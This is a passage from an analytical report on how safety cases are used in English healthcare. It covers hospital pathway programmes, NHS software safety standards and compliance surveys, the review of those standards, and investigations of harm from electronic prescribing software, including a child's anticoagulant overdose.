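Leaders also worried that a safety case might divert money to one pathway while worse problems elsewhere went unexamined, because boards have a legal obligation to act on safety risks that come to their attention. One leader feared ending up with "a perfect patch" surrounded by terrible care. Writing a safety case for every pathway wouldn't solve this, because there would be hundreds and nobody would read them. Another leader worried about what would happen if the documents reached the media.

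### What the outcome data could show

The programme's data can't establish whether patients became safer. Each team chose its own measures, such as the percentage of patients whose medicines were correct 24 hours after admission. Teams were supposed to plot these measures on control charts, which help distinguish real change from normal variation. In the first phase, they had about one day of training in this.

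The teams specified 67 measures between them, and Woodcock and colleagues independently analysed the data for 49. Some teams did the work well, but others had problems, many of them basic. One team recorded the time of a diagnostic test without the date, so a four-hour wait looked the same as a 28-hour one. Another counted a check of a patient's medicines as complete only if staff had done all ten parts, so a ward that went from doing five parts for every patient to nine would have scored zero both times.

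Routine hospital data also caused problems. The team trying to reduce readmissions found that its hospital's method of calculating them was flawed, and had to clean the data first. In the Parkinson's project, too few patients met the criteria for the team to analyse change over time on any of its measures.

Apparent improvements were also hard to interpret. At one hospital, the proportion of patients who went into surgery with a completed care plan rose from 65% to 78%. But the team had abandoned the change meant to produce the increase, because of uncertainty over the hospital's IT contract, so something else may have caused it.

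Some teams had no proper baseline because they started fixing hazards before they had measured anything. Woodcock and colleagues think this was understandable, given how serious some of the hazards were. These early fixes are also some of the better evidence that the analysis changed what people did, but they made any effect on patients much harder to demonstrate.

Better records would have solved only part of the problem, because each team tracked changes within its own hospital. In the Health Foundation's earlier Safer Patients Initiative, according to Illingworth, all the participating hospitals improved on at least half of 43 measures, but many comparison hospitals outside the initiative were improving at the same time. Without a similar comparison, there was no way to tell whether even a clear improvement under Safer Clinical Systems would have happened anyway.

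The data are too poor to show that the programme failed, either. Liberati and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited ability to assess whether safety cases made care safer.

### The view from inside the programme

People who had worked on the method were more hopeful. In *The development of safety cases for healthcare services*, Sujan (2015) presents two early examples of safety cases for whole services, including one for shift handover. Sujan concludes that safety cases might help hospitals improve services and communicate about safety, but accepts that healthcare might need to adapt them and that staff and regulators would need education. Two examples can show that it is possible to write a safety case for a service, but they are weak evidence that doing so makes the service safer.

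Hospital 4 worked on handover between daytime and out-of-hours teams, and collecting the data put considerable strain on staff. The team struggled to use the hospital's IT systems, some data were missing, and they had only one month of baseline figures to compare with later results.

Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli responded to the evaluation in an editorial, *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2024). They think safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety practice. The English NHS already requires safety cases for health software, but that area has a narrow technical focus and limited support from organisations, so it may not be a good test of what safety cases could do for patient care more widely.

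Both declared that they had been on the Safer Clinical Systems team, and a 2010 report from the University of Warwick lists Sujan as one of its site coordinators. They had also worked together on the 2016 cross-industry review. They know the practical difficulties better than most outsiders, but they were defending a method they had helped bring into hospitals. The evaluators were independent of the support team, although the Health Foundation also paid for their work. Their findings were much less positive than the charity's early publicity. In February 2013, the Health Foundation had called the first evidence from the hospitals "encouraging" and the approach "really promising".

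### Would a regulator have made the difference?

Liberati and colleagues suggest that hospital leaders may not have felt compelled to reduce the risks further because no regulator required it. This could well be part of the explanation, since a board that ignored a safety case faced no obvious outside penalty and constantly had incidents and inspections to deal with. The penicillamine alert, by contrast, came with a deadline and the threat of regulatory action.

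A regulator would have helped less with the writing. Teams found it hard to set the boundaries of their pathways, use the techniques and construct an argument, and some of these difficulties continued well into the extension. A regulator could have rejected a weak safety case, but the same clinicians would have had to write the next one. In the industries that developed these methods, highly trained safety engineers design the controls. Liberati and colleagues think that healthcare would need dedicated specialists too, and that the cost of changing the whole system could be enormous.

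It is also unclear what a regulator could do about an unsafe pathway. An offshore regulator can stop a platform from operating until its owner fixes a problem, but closing an emergency admissions unit would leave its patients without care or send them to another hospital, which might have the same staff shortage. A regulator might add pressure for national action on staffing and IT, but it could not expect a hospital to solve these problems alone.

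Involving a regulator might have made the documents less honest. The team that found 99 ways to fail was writing for its own board. If the team had expected an inspector to judge the hospital on its findings, it would have had a strong reason to report fewer failures or describe them more gently. Some leaders were already nervous about publicity even though the safety cases were only internal.

Safer Clinical Systems was a reasonable test of whether hospitals could use safety cases to assure themselves that their care was safe, which was the main purpose Lord Cullen had intended. The conditions were fairly favourable, because the teams had protected time, the charity's money and, at first, expert advisers. A national requirement would also apply to hospitals that had none of these.

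## Surveys, interviews and focus groups on safety cases for NHS software

England already requires safety cases for hospital software nationally, so researchers can see what ordinary organisations do without money and advisers from a charity. Some have read the safety cases to judge their quality, and others have counted how many exist.

### What the reports contained

*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) reports what 34 people said at three one-day workshops in February and March 2016. NHS Digital, which then looked after the standards, ran the workshops, and most participants were clinical safety officers, software engineers or safety assessors. In groups of five, they spent 20 minutes on each of five topics, from how to define the system to who accepts the remaining risk. Five NHS Digital safety experts then read the clinical safety case reports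 for 20 systems, including software for prescribing, maternity care and managing beds. Only one expert read each report, so the study did not check whether a second reader would have agreed.

NHS Digital chose both the participants and the reports, and two of the five authors worked there, including White, the business lead for the manufacturers' standard. They had good reason to hope that the standards worked, which makes their criticisms more believable. The reports may also have been better than average, because all 20 had gone to NHS Digital for formal review, and organisations probably take more care when they expect an outside reader.

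Habli and colleagues found that organisations widely used hazard logs and safety case reports, which gave them a common language for software risks. Clinicians led most of the analysis, and organisations had come to regard the clinical safety officer's advice as necessary before they approved a system.

The contents of the reports were weaker. Habli and colleagues drew a diagram of the argument that the standards imply. In this argument, software is safe to use in a particular setting because the team has found the hazards and has either reduced each risk to an agreed level or shown that the benefits outweigh it. The reports and workshop discussions often gave too little detail to tell whether the evidence supported this argument.

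Most of the reports lacked a detailed description of the software and the place where people would use it, and participants said writing this description was often the hardest part of the work. A senior clinician said that "if you ask 24 clinicians about e-prescribing you'll get 24 different answers".

Many of the hazards were either too technical or too general. A clinician cannot tell from "network unavailability" what could happen to a patient, and "wrong prescription" could appear in the log of any hospital, even one that uses paper records. Hospitals commonly started from the manufacturer's hazard log because they thought the manufacturer had more skill and time. They were then supposed to adapt it to their own wards, but one participant described a single clinician doing the work at the last minute, with hazards "often lifted from other documents".

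Teams had little data for scoring the hazards, and usually no figure for how often staff used a function, so they could not work out how often it failed. Some decided on the overall rating first and then looked for a severity and a likelihood to match. Others overrated risks because they scored the chance of a fault instead of the chance that it would harm someone. Late electronic prescriptions, for example, may be fairly common but hardly ever harm patients on a ward with a good paper backup. Some analysts did not mind the lack of precision because they used the scores mainly to rank hazards. Imprecise scores are reasonable for ranking, but under the standards, the scores also determine which risks are acceptable.

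Training was the most common control, even though participants considered it a weak one. They wanted safety cases to specify what users had learned to do. Many were uneasy about relying on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor will probably notice an obviously wrong result, but is much less likely to notice a wrong result that looks plausible.

Participants could not always tell who had accepted the remaining risk or on what basis. Senior managers mostly relied on the clinical safety officer, and the reports rarely recorded the clinical reasons for accepting a risk.

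The most important finding on whether safety cases change decisions is that teams commonly analysed the risks late, when redesigning the software was too expensive and only training and workarounds were left. Organisations that did provide people and money for safety work typically used them to confirm that the risk was acceptable instead of finding out whether it was. This is close to what Leveson predicted. Habli and colleagues describe no launch that a safety case stopped or postponed, although the workshop questions did not ask for examples.

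Participants also wanted to see examples of good safety cases. Almost no hazard logs or reports for health software were public, so each team had to learn from its own attempts or from a supplier's template. Participants asked for anonymised hazard logs and practical guidance on running a hazard workshop.

### Can the method work for digital health?

Two of the same researchers took up this question after the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, the forerunner of HSSIB, investigated "smart" infusion pumps, which check a dose against a library of drugs. In December 2020 the branch suggested that hospitals use safety cases when they introduce such technology. The hospitals it had examined did not properly understand who would use the pumps or how the pumps would connect to other systems and change existing practice.

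Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, think a safety case could have helped. For instance, a hospital that wrote its own drug library would have to record why it had not used a standard one and how it would prevent doctors from confusing the concentrations. After the launch, staff could check the pumps' event logs to see whether nurses were overriding warnings more often than the team had assumed. The example persuasively illustrates what a careful hospital could do, but no hospital in it had written a safety case.

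Like the cross-industry review, Sujan and Habli accept that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes. They think this is partly because supporters seldom specify which benefit they expect or how a safety case would produce it. They think healthcare could produce better evidence than other industries, because it has experience evaluating complicated changes and because harm to patients is common enough to measure.

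They also take five conditions for a successful safety case regime from a 2012 Australian working paper by Hopkins:

- an established system for managing risks or hazards
- a legal requirement to make the case to a regulator
- a competent and independent regulator
- involvement of the workforce
- a general duty of care on the operator

They conclude that most health systems do not meet these conditions. The English software standards come closest to meeting the first and fourth, since they set out a process and put a clinician in charge of it. They fall well short of the second and third, because a hospital normally approves its own safety case and no regulator has to read it.

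Sujan and Habli therefore suggest that healthcare should, at least in the short term, use safety cases to improve services and not as a mandatory regulatory tool. This fits the cross-industry review's advice to hospitals, and both rely on voluntary effort. NHS software is a partial test of what voluntary effort achieves. The standards formally applied to all of it, but Sujan and Habli note that in 2021 the NHS enforced them only for systems that connected directly to its national infrastructure, so compliance was close to voluntary for the rest.

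### Counting the safety cases

Until 2025 nobody knew how many digital systems the NHS used or how many of them had a safety case. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent a freedom of information request to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England for their paper *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Public bodies have a legal duty to answer such requests, though they can claim exemptions. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of those reported how many digital technologies they used, which came to 14,747 in total.

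That is a count of deployments, so if 60 trusts use the same prescribing software, it counts 60 times. This is the right unit for the hospitals' own safety cases, but a poor guide to how many products are on the market. It is also a poor guide to how many manufacturers have failed to write a safety case, because one missing report from a popular supplier could be counted dozens of times.

The researchers called a deployment "fully assured" if the organisation held both safety case reports, the manufacturer's under DCB0129 and its own under DCB0160.

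| Reports held by the organisation | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Its own only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The totals differ because some organisations answered one question and not another. A trust might know how many systems had both reports but not how many had only one. Each of the four percentages therefore describes a slightly different group of organisations, and none covers all 14,747 deployments. The percentages add up to 100.7%.

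The best-known figure from the study, that more than 10,000 technologies have no documented assurance, is an estimate. The organisations that answered every question reported 5,982 such technologies. Oskrochi and colleagues applied the percentage, 70.1%, to all 14,747 deployments and arrived at 10,470, slightly more than the roughly 10,300 this would give. Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* then reported the estimate as a finding. The estimate depends on organisations with incomplete records doing as well as the others. They may have been doing worse, since several bodies that gave no figures said they had no central register of clinical systems.

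The typical organisation did better than the overall figure suggests. The median organisation had fully assured 25.6% of its deployments, and the mean was 34.7%, compared with 17.3% of all deployments combined. If one trust has both reports for 5 of its 10 systems and another has them for 19 of its 190, the average of the two trusts' rates is 30%, but only 12% of the 200 systems are fully assured, because the larger collection counts for more. The real figures differ in the same direction, so organisations that listed more software generally had both reports for a smaller share of it.

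This could mean that large trusts cannot keep up, or it could reflect what each organisation counted. One trust reported 1,115 technologies and three reported only three each, which is hard to believe of a modern hospital. One organisation counted just its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A trust that lists only its most important software will get a high score, because that software is the most likely to have a safety case. Of the 13 organisations that reported both documents for everything, eight were integrated care boards, which generally use few clinical systems. But one of the 13 had 50 technologies, so full compliance is possible for a fairly large collection.

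The confidence intervals do not capture this problem. The calculation behind the narrow interval for the 70.1% figure (69.1% to 71.1%) treats the 8,536 deployments as independent, but they came from 143 organisations, each with its own definition and filing system. A large error in these counts would change the exact percentages but not the broad finding that most deployments had no paperwork on record.

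### What a missing report means

A trust that could not produce a report may never have had one, or it may have failed to ask for the manufacturer's report or lost track of it. One trust replied that it did not request the DCB0129 document when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that nobody recorded it. The study sometimes overstates its findings. For example, it describes the 70.1% as having "no risk assessment", although the replies show only what each organisation could find in its own records.

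Software that never had a safety case may still be safe. In October 2024, a council of clinical safety officers argued that the risk was probably lower for old systems that had run without trouble for many years. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, citing faults that persisted for years in systems that seemed to work. A mapping error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that GPs use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, gave wrong scores from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Another fault, in the national breast screening system, lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women.

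These examples show that a history without known incidents does not prove a system is safe. The Nimrod team made the mistake of assuming it did. The examples are weaker evidence for safety cases, because they do not show that writing one would have exposed the fault. A team could easily write "incorrect risk score" in a hazard log, list "testing by the manufacturer" as the control, and never find the mapping error.

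A safety case report on file may still be a poor one. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess quality, and they acknowledge that some safety cases are lightly edited templates or copies of another organisation's. Habli and colleagues had earlier found similar problems in documents that NHS Digital had reviewed. *What good looks like in clinical safety* (Oskrochi and Grimes, 2026) proposes a tool for assessing the quality of these documents. If researchers applied such a tool to a random sample, they would almost certainly find that fewer than 17.3% of deployments had a good safety case.

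None of this research compares harm to patients from software with and without a safety case. A simple comparison of incident reports would be misleading. If trusts with complete paperwork reported more software incidents than the rest, their software might be more dangerous, or their staff might be better at noticing and reporting problems. Good management is also likely to lead to both more safety cases and fewer accidents.

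The number of reported harms would also be small. Habli and colleagues cite a review of 850 software-related events reported nationally between 2005 and 2011. About two-thirds were hazardous, but only 3%, or about 25 events in seven years, involved patient harm, including three deaths. Patient harm in general may be common enough to study, as Sujan and Habli suggest, but harm that staff recognise as coming from software and then report is much rarer. This is partly because staff work around a fault without reporting it, or blame a bad outcome on another part of the patient's care.

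Many hospitals run the same prescribing system, so a more practical study could compare hospitals that have written their own safety case for it with hospitals that have not. Researchers would test them all for the same known hazards, such as whether typing "penicill" into the allergy field still brings up only penicillamine. This would show whether the hospitals with safety cases had fixed more of these hazards, though it would not measure harm.

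### Why so many are missing

The organisations gave some explanations in their replies. One did not start its clinical safety process until 2022 and decided to apply it only to new systems and upgrades. Another reviewed old systems when they were developed further or after a serious incident. Some thought "health IT" meant only software that directly manages care, such as patient records or prescribing tools, although the standards define it much more broadly.

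Oskrochi and colleagues call these responses "substandard" and argue that the definitions are clear. This is a little harsh, because so many organisations misread the standards that the standards themselves are probably part of the problem. Oskrochi and colleagues also point out that later NHS guidance limits the standards to products that influence care in "real-time or near-real-time", a condition missing from the original specification. Habli and colleagues had already found that professionals who worked with the standards disagreed about basic terms such as "intended use".

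In 2026 Roy-Highley, Oskrochi and colleagues published a second analysis, *Unfit for the future?*, which used the written comments and previously unpublished staffing figures. According to a press release from BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, 163 organisations reported their clinical safety officers' working hours. Trusts averaged the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers, and integrated care boards averaged 0.4.

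Trusts in the 2025 study reported an average of 107 deployments, so a full-time officer would be responsible for about 82. With roughly 220 working days in a year, the officer would have less than three days a year for each deployment's hazard workshop, report, incidents and upgrades. The actual time is probably less, because the written comments suggested that most officers did this work alongside another job. In 11 organisations it was part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. A chief nurse has the authority to stop a launch but may not have time to read the hazard log.

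The press release reports 211 replies and 14,848 technologies for the original survey, while the 2025 paper reports 204 and 14,747. The press release also counts 37 organisations that claimed exemptions, one more than the paper. Late replies might account for these differences, but the press release does not explain them. The differences are too small to matter, and the headline shares are still 70% and 17%.

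Roy-Highley and colleagues identify four causes that reinforce each other: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes, and the habit of treating the safety officer's role as an extra duty. A few organisations illustrated the first cause by refusing to release information about their safety cases on the grounds that it concerned the prevention of crime, or health and safety. But the researchers drew these causes from short comments on a form designed mainly to collect numbers. They could not ask anyone to explain an answer, and they acknowledge that interviews would have given them more depth. The survey also left out GP practices and adult social care, which are likely to have fewer specialists.

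Nobody routinely checks compliance or penalises organisations that ignore the standards, so a manager with too little money can leave a safety case unwritten without penalty. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the council of clinical safety officers, told Digital Health News that the findings were "alarming but not surprising", because trusts were adopting more technology without a matching increase in safety staff. Weak enforcement and understaffing are both plausible explanations, but they need different remedies. Inspections would do little for a trust that has nobody to write safety cases, and trusts might soon move extra safety staff to other work if nobody inspected.

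Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) propose that the Care Quality Commission enforce the standards, that safety officers have a proper career structure, and that a central body assess products while hospitals manage local risks. They also recommend a public database of manufacturers' reports, which would be cheap compared with the other proposals and would mean that hundreds of organisations no longer each had to ask for the same document.

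Three of the 2025 paper's four authors disclosed commercial interests in this field. Oskrochi works as a paid clinical safety officer for digital health companies. Grimes owns Curistica, a consultancy that sells clinical safety services to such companies and NHS bodies, and has shares in Tortus AI. Roy-Highley is medical director of a digital health company. The counts came from the NHS organisations' own replies, so these interests could hardly have changed them much. But the interests are a reason to look more carefully at the proposed remedies, because some would increase demand for services that two of the authors sell.

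### The national review

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024 and held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts. According to NHS England, every group wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and participants thought voluntary compliance would not be enough. They found no existing standard that could replace the two. They also thought current compliance checks were inadequate and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that did not comply.

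People who write safety cases for a living could be expected to support the duty to write them. The manufacturers' support is more informative because they bear some of the cost, although an established company may not mind a rule that is harder for a small competitor to meet, and some participants said that smaller companies struggled. NHS England published only a summary, which does not give the number of participants or any example of a safety case that had protected a patient. It credits the standards with creating a "mature digital clinical safety ecosystem", which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 survey.

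Participants widely supported sorting products into tiers, with stricter requirements for riskier ones, much as regulators classify medical devices. A trust's one or two safety officers could then spend their time on prescribing software rather than a room-booking tool. But someone would have to assign a tier before the product had been properly analysed. Suppliers would have an obvious reason to argue for a low tier, and the inconsistent scoring that Habli and colleagues found suggests that organisations would disagree about which tier was right.

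All the groups also thought the standards had serious gaps, including on artificial intelligence, interactions between complex systems and modern ways of developing software. Manufacturers used to release a system in one piece, but many now change it continuously in small steps. A supplier that updated one product every two weeks would give each hospital 26 updates a year to consider.

Khozam, the lead pharmacist for electronic prescribing at West London NHS Trust, makes a stronger criticism in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025). Khozam argues that the standards were written for fixed, predictable software. Khozam says they assume that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all its risks and that it will work in use as it did in testing, and that AI breaks all three assumptions. The second claim, about testing, is overstated, because the standards require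 organisations to keep monitoring a system after launch. The other two are fair, especially for a product whose supplier can replace the underlying model without the hospital seeing any change.

A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Its 41 questions included whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements and whether experienced people who are not registered clinicians should be able to become safety officers. One option for old systems was to relax the requirements for those with a record of safe use. This would clear much of the backlog quickly, but it would also have allowed the faulty QRISK2 calculator to pass at any time before 2016, unless the hospital or practice had to show that it had looked for errors, not just that nobody had reported any.

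*My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026) is one of the responses. Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, thinks the standards are the right instrument but that organisations have reduced them to paperwork completed to satisfy procurement. He wants patients to have a part in the process, and safety officers to have more time, authority and protection. He also wants digital incidents to feed into the NHS's national system for learning from patient safety events. This last proposal would improve the evidence most, because researchers cannot compare harm from different systems until someone records which system was involved.

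The consultation's structure may limit what it can achieve. NHS England told respondents that changes to the standards themselves would probably come from the second of its three parts, which covered matters such as scope, terminology and the safety officer's role. The questions on compliance, old systems and AI were in the third part, on guidance and wider support, where answers were optional. NHS England has promised to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed changes, but apparently had not done so by early December 2026.

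## Investigations of harm: safety cases and hospital prescribing software

England's health safety investigators have twice looked into what happens to patients when a hospital has no safety case for its ePMA (electronic prescribing and medicines administration) software, which staff use to prescribe drugs and record each dose. Counts of missing safety cases don't show this. The first investigation, published in 2022, began with an overdose given to one child. The second, published in 2026, examined how hospitals buy the software and who checks that it is safe.

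### An adult system on a children's ward

In March 2020 a four-year-old girl called Felicity was in hospital with a complex heart condition. She had already had strokes and bleeding in the brain when doctors found a blood clot in her leg. Treating the clot could make the bleeding worse, so specialists agreed by email on a dose of 100 units of the anticoagulant dalteparin per kilogram, twice a day. Felicity weighed 15.2 kg, and the junior doctor who wrote the prescription correctly worked out 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500.

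HSIB's *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a 2022 report by the forerunner of HSSIB, describes how the doctor prescribed 15,000 units of dalteparin instead of 1,500. He typed the drug's name into the ePMA system and selected it from a "quick list" meant for adults. The software filled in 15,000 units, the contents of an adult syringe. He intended to change the figure to 1,500 but didn't. He wrote "as per discussion with haematology" in the comment box, although the dose discussed was 1,500 units.

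Nurses gave Felicity the wrong dose five times between Friday evening and Sunday evening, although several people thought it looked high and one nurse called it "whacking". The pharmacist also thought it looked high at first, but she was behind with her work, noticed the "15" without taking in the zeros, and skipped her usual calculation. The comment about haematology and the pharmacist's approval reassured each of them. Early on Monday, a nurse who had seen an unfamiliar purple box of the drug and knew that Felicity had vomited blood recalculated the dose and raised the alarm. A scan showed a new bleed in the brain. Felicity's family told HSIB that she could walk and speak before this hospital stay and has been unable to since.

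The new software also removed a warning sign by printing all pharmacy worksheets on white paper. They had been pink for children and yellow for adults.

### What the safety documents covered

The trust had introduced the software for adults in 2012, with three trained clinical safety officers and a clinical safety assessment. In May 2019 it extended the software to Felicity's ward, the first children's area to use it. The standard for hospitals, DCB0160, applies again when a system's use changes in this way, but HSIB could not establish whether the trust had done another assessment.

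The supplier said it had issued a safety case for every release. HSIB read one for an earlier release, in which the supplier concluded that the product posed no unacceptable risk to patients if hospitals used it as specified. The supplier also expected each hospital to test the software thoroughly and control any hazards from its own set-up, for instance by making sure staff in each role, including those treating children, saw the right list of drugs.

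This is very close to the hazard that injured Felicity. The supplier had anticipated it in general terms and left the hospital to control it. A supplier also told the investigators that it would expect a trust using adult settings for children to say so in a safety case and deal with the risk. The investigators found no evidence that this trust had done so.

A safety case for the children's ward would have had many problems to cover. Pharmacists had been unable to approve a children's template for dalteparin because the software couldn't make the judgements needed when rounding doses. The product they preferred for children appeared greyed out. The built-in dose calculator worked only if someone had entered the child's weight, and the doctor had never heard of anyone using it. There appeared to be no alert for an excessive dose of dalteparin, and some features that the trust had planned and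 tested never reached the live system. Staff already knew about several of these problems, so someone would probably have raised at least one in a hazard workshop.

It is less certain that the workshop would have led to a fix, because the team could have listed the existing checks by pharmacists and nurses as the control. Felicity's overdose got past seven checks. These were not independent, because the staff were all relying on the same prescription with the same comment beside it, so whatever reassured one person was likely to reassure the next. If a team had assumed that the checks were independent and that each caught nine wrong doses in ten, it would have calculated that only one wrong dose in ten million would get past all seven, and could reasonably have rated the risk as very low.

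A test would have been more useful than another check. The nuclear regulator told HSIB that when someone adapts equipment beyond the manufacturer's original scope, the safety case needs particular attention and should include user tests in a range of situations. On this ward, a user test could have involved prescribing dalteparin for an imaginary 15 kg child to see what the software suggested.

Some other hospitals had set up their systems in ways that might have prevented the overdose. At one, the software would block such a dose until someone overrode it. Another's software generally filled in a low dose, so a doctor who forgot to edit it would usually prescribe too little. But the investigators also found systems that accepted potentially fatal test doses without an alert. Safety cases also varied between trusts. One trust had only the supplier's original document for adult prescribing,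 and several pointed to a risk register when asked for a safety case.

### What one overdose can establish

The investigation shows how the harm happened in far more detail than a survey could. It also shows that a supplier's safety case can contain a relevant warning that nobody at the hospital acts on. It can't show that a local safety case would have saved Felicity, because nobody can know what that safety case would have contained or how the trust would have responded.

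Because these investigations start from harm, they also tend to find safety cases that were missing or failed, and to miss any that worked. If a hospital noticed the adult list while writing a safety case and removed it from the children's ward, there would be no overdose to investigate. Investigations of harm therefore can't show how often safety cases are missing, fail or work. Hindsight also makes the adult quick list look like an obvious hazard, when it would have been one of many in a workshop in 2019.

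Paper prescribing was not safe either. The trust gave the number of errors on paper prescriptions as one reason for introducing the software on a children's ward.

### How safety cases travel from supplier to hospital

The second investigation was broader and did not start from a single injury. Between May 2025 and March 2026, HSSIB visited six trusts of different sizes and levels of digital experience, and interviewed 29 of their staff, eight people from four software manufacturers, and national bodies. It organised the evidence with STAMP, an accident analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, whose objections to safety cases are described earlier in this report. Investigators using STAMP map who is supposed to control each risk, what power they have over others, and what information they get about whether the control is working.

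The method suits a problem spread across several organisations, but HSSIB generally does not report how many trusts or suppliers described each difficulty. Its findings therefore show that these difficulties occur, but not how common they are.

Manufacturers have to give the buyer their hazard log and safety case, but staff said that some refuse to share them until the hospital has signed a contract, citing confidentiality or intellectual property. Some ask for a non-disclosure agreement even then. After signing, the hospital can no longer use the documents to choose between products, and one clinical safety officer said that hospitals often have no leverage left to make the supplier comply. Safety may not have decided the purchase anyway, as one person told the investigators that "the only thing that mattered was the price".

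Buyers may also assume that someone else has checked a product. At the time of the investigation, 21 manufacturers offered ePMA through a national procurement framework, a list of suppliers that the NHS recommends hospitals buy from. To join, manufacturers declare that they meet the safety standard, and they review their answers every year. The body that runs the framework does not verify those answers, but HSSIB found that people assumed a listed product was good or safe.

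Hospital staff said that suppliers don't always offer an updated safety case with a new version of the software and may send only a release note listing the changes. This makes it harder for the hospital to update its own hazard log. A temporary project team usually buys the system and disbands once it is running, so the people best placed to ask the supplier for more may have moved on.

### Who is responsible after configuration?

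Suppliers design ePMA so that hospitals can change how it works, including its alerts for high-risk drugs. Several manufacturers told HSSIB that they were responsible for the system's safety only until a hospital configured it, after which the hospital was responsible for the risk. Hospitals have to do much of this configuration before they can use the software, so on this view much of the manufacturers' responsibility ends before the first patient receives a drug.

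The suppliers are right that they can't know every local change, but they know best how the parts of their software interact, and a hospital may not realise that changing one setting affects another. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where it says the manufacturer remains the "design authority" for safety-critical software and must approve any change to it, including safety-related configuration. It cites the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on drones, a narrow basis for a statement about the whole industry.

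Copying the rule in full would be difficult. A supplier with 40 hospital customers would have to review 40 sets of drug lists and alerts, and a hospital might wait weeks for permission to correct a dangerous setting. A narrower rule could require the supplier's approval only for major changes, such as using an adult system for children. Under that rule, which would have covered Felicity's ward, the supplier would have had to look at the adult quick list before a doctor there used it.

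### Same software, different protection

Since 2019, hospitals have used the ePRaSE (ePrescribing Risk and Safety Evaluation) programme's online tool to work through simulated prescriptions and see which known errors their system helps to prevent. According to HSSIB, trusts with the same manufacturer's software differed markedly in how well their systems reduced prescribing risks, and local set-up and maintenance influenced this more than the manufacturer's design. A Newcastle University doctoral thesis, *How safe are electronic prescribing systems?*, similarly found that scores from 45 hospitals varied independently of the software vendor.

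*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026), an American study, measured a similar pattern in Medi-Span, a database that hospitals connect to their record systems to produce drug warnings. In the test, hospital staff enter dangerous prescriptions for fictitious patients, and the score is the percentage of these prescriptions that trigger a suitable warning. The researchers compared Medi-Span with every warning switched on against Medi-Span as hospitals had set it up in 2018.

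| Type of prescription | Product with every warning on | Average hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal | 100% | 81.2% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route, such as by mouth instead of injection | 50% | 95.3% |

Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall. In data from 2017 to 2019, the make of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation. Hospital size, ownership and the other characteristics in the model explained little more. Co and colleagues attribute the rest largely to choices made in configuring the product.

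Two of the five authors worked for Medi-Span's maker, which had an interest in attributing the problem to the hospitals. Switching on every warning isn't necessarily safer, because doctors who see too many tend to ignore them. One English trust told HSIB that it had turned off its lowest level of drug interaction alerts for this reason. Hospitals also did much better than the product alone at catching drugs given by the wrong route, so local set-up can add protection as well as remove it. None of this changes the main result, which is that the same product protected patients much better in some hospitals than in others.

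A supplier's safety case cannot prove on its own that the software protects patients in a particular hospital. The supplier may correctly claim, with good tests to support it, that the software can warn about an excessive dose. But a patient benefits only if the hospital has switched on the warning, entered the patient's weight and kept the settings up to date. A claim about patients therefore needs evidence from the system as their own hospital has configured it, and this evidence belongs in the hospital's safety case. The 2025 survey of NHS organisations suggests that most deployments have no hospital safety case on record.

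An ePRaSE result could provide some of this evidence. NHS England's digital staff told HSSIB that the test would show objectively whether a hospital was controlling key risks, and that hospitals should repeat it after major changes. The investigators recommended in 2019 that the NHS consider requiring the test every year, but in 2026 they made only a "safety observation" encouraging hospitals and manufacturers to take part.

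In the latest round, 107 organisations completed the assessment, according to the programme's own account in Health Tech Digital's *ePRaSE recognised in latest HSSIB investigation as key tool*. Trusts that had taken it in consecutive rounds showed early signs of improvement. This is encouraging, although trusts that keep volunteering may be more committed to safety than the rest, or may have learned what the test covers. Researchers could also use these scores to compare hospitals with and without their own safety case for the same software, as suggested earlier.

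### The oversight gap

NHS England maintains the safety standards, but HSSIB found that it gets no feedback on whether trusts follow them and takes no action when they don't. Staff at one trust said that breaking the rules on handling patient information, by contrast, did have consequences.

Some NHS England staff thought that the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, should enforce the standards. The CQC said that it did not enforce them. It said it might be able to confirm that a hospital had a safety case for its prescribing software, but would be unlikely to assess it because of the technical skills required. A hospital could therefore satisfy an inspector with a document as inaccurate as the Nimrod safety case. Chief pharmacists reported that some inspectors asked about compliance and others didn't.

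The CQC said it concentrates on outcomes, such as whether a medication error has occurred. This approach can miss unsafe software because incident reports don't reliably identify it. HSSIB searched 540,646 records in the national incident system, dated from October 2023 to April 2025, and found 127 that directly attributed an incident to ePMA. Even these gave little information about what had gone wrong with the software. Warnings can also take years to spread. A hospital pharmacist reported the confusion between penicillin and penicillamine in 2019, six years before the national alert.

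The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, but the manufacturer decides whether its prescribing software counts as one. If the manufacturer decides it doesn't, no regulator routinely checks that decision. The MHRA told HSSIB that it had received no reports about ePMA through its incident scheme, which accepts reports about software only if the software is a medical device.

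### Recommendations and replies

HSIB published official replies to its 2022 recommendations, three of which dealt with regulating the software. The later investigation describes the progress made on each.

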